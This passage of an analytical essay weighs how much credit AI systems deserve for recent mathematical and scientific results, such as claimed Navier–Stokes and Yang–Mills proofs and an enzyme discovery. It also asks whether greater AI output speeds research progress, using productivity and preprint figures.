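OpenAI says the Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours, plus 17 to put it into Lean and check it. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. If they all worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years of full-time work. This success may therefore owe as much to the number of agents as to the ability of each, whereas most of the October results came from one agent at a time.

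The proofs that survive checking suggest that a problem can stay open for a long time without needing that much work. Some problems had received little attention, and Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems proved easy once someone made a modest effort. But neglect doesn't explain every case, because the release included answers to 16 problems that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, had worked on for years. If those answers are right, a machine quickly solved problems that one of the ablest people in the field had not.

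### The problem of credit

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the systems that produced these proofs learned mathematics from people. In Epoch AI's test, the models had no internet access, but each still had a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A correct proof may therefore depend heavily on what people had already worked out.

Sometimes the machine has only found an answer that people had already published. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that his website called a problem open if he did not know of a solution, and that the model had found existing papers he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* points out that finding these papers was still useful. Swanson's work on fish oil also relied on overlooked knowledge, but he drew a new conclusion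 from what he read, which GPT-5 had not done.

The later results are harder to assess, because an AI can produce a new proof that still depends on recent human work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that AI generated the mathematical arguments and that the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs. But Scientific American reports that OpenAI's press release about a result on the soficity problem, a question about whether finite structures can approximate certain infinite ones, left out two recent papers by mathematicians. One critic argued that those papers show people had not been stuck. They might have solved the problem soon without AI, in which case the AI saved much less time than the problem's age suggests.

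Credit for the Navier–Stokes solution is more bitterly disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. They also claim that OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing power, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies the allegations.

The same difficulty has come up in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Suppose the group would have finished in one more year without help. If Claude supplied the last step at once, it shortened a five-year project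 to four years, making it 1.25 times as fast. If the group would never have found the last step, Claude's contribution was much greater. Even then, the discovery would not show that Claude could have done the first four years' work.

Von Neumann learned from books and colleagues, so a machine's dependence on other people's work does not by itself count against it. A projection from history depends on how much more one mind can do than another with the same knowledge. If a machine's proof relies only on published papers, mathematicians could have read them too, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why they had not found the proof. They may have lacked the time or patience, or the insight.

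In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, exists in the strict mathematical sense. This is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that with "ten Balabans", people would have finished by the 1990s. If he is right, the delay of more than thirty years came from a shortage of able people willing to do very complicated work, not from missing experiments or ideas. His remark supports the value of more minds at least as much as that of better ones.

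Witten also believes the other part of the problem, the "mass gap", is probably far from solved, because there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on. If AI systems solved it soon, that would be better evidence of their own ability than the proof they have produced.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI has proved. Five physicists convened by the company checked whether the Lean proof, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had not released the 1,147-page written proof and did not claim to understand it fully. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the official problem explicitly rules out this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory.

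Comparing AI systems that have the same information would partly separate ability from knowledge. In Epoch AI's test, all five models had the same library and budget, so neither can explain why only Astra solved anything. But the companies had trained the models on different material, and Astra may have learned more mathematics beforehand. In a stricter test, researchers would train systems of different sizes on the same texts, all written before a particular discovery, and see which could make that discovery.

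### More output and faster progress

Even if a machine deserves full credit for its work, more work does not always speed up progress in proportion. AI companies have begun to measure how much their systems speed up AI research, but Tadepalli notes that each reports different figures and that there is no agreed measure.

Anthropic estimated, using its own models to make the ratings, that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. In September the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, since research would be only 1.35 times as fast even if that 26 per cent of the work took no time.

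The absence of a doubling also casts doubt on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the survey Cunningham and colleagues used. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, or they may do four times as much of some tasks while the company still waits for computing power or for decisions about what to do next. Either way, AI's share of the work has risen rapidly while the pace has so far changed much less, though six months is a short time to judge.

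There is a similar gap in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Some of the extra code may also have had little value.

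These figures support the sceptics' point about bottlenecks. But most people in the study still made the decisions themselves, so the study measures the value of faster coding more than the value of better judgement.

Progress in mathematics is harder to measure than the number of papers. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. But a paper is of little use to mathematicians who cannot follow it, because they need to understand a proof to learn new methods from it. One mathematician who tried to read an OpenAI manuscript on one of his favourite problems said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". A machine could perhaps build on a correct proof that no person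 understands, in which case human mathematics might advance slowly while the machines' store of results grew quickly.

Open-ended research also requires judging which results are worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not have read the answers during training, which avoids part of the problem of credit. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly on one of the questions.

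Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail at such work, the judges already had their own answers in mind, and stronger models have come out since. But the study suggests that an agent may be able to carry out research without yet being able to produce research that experts accept. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games because the rules determined who had won each one. An agent practising how to judge research has no comparable score to learn from, and may have to wait for people or further experiments to show whether it was right.
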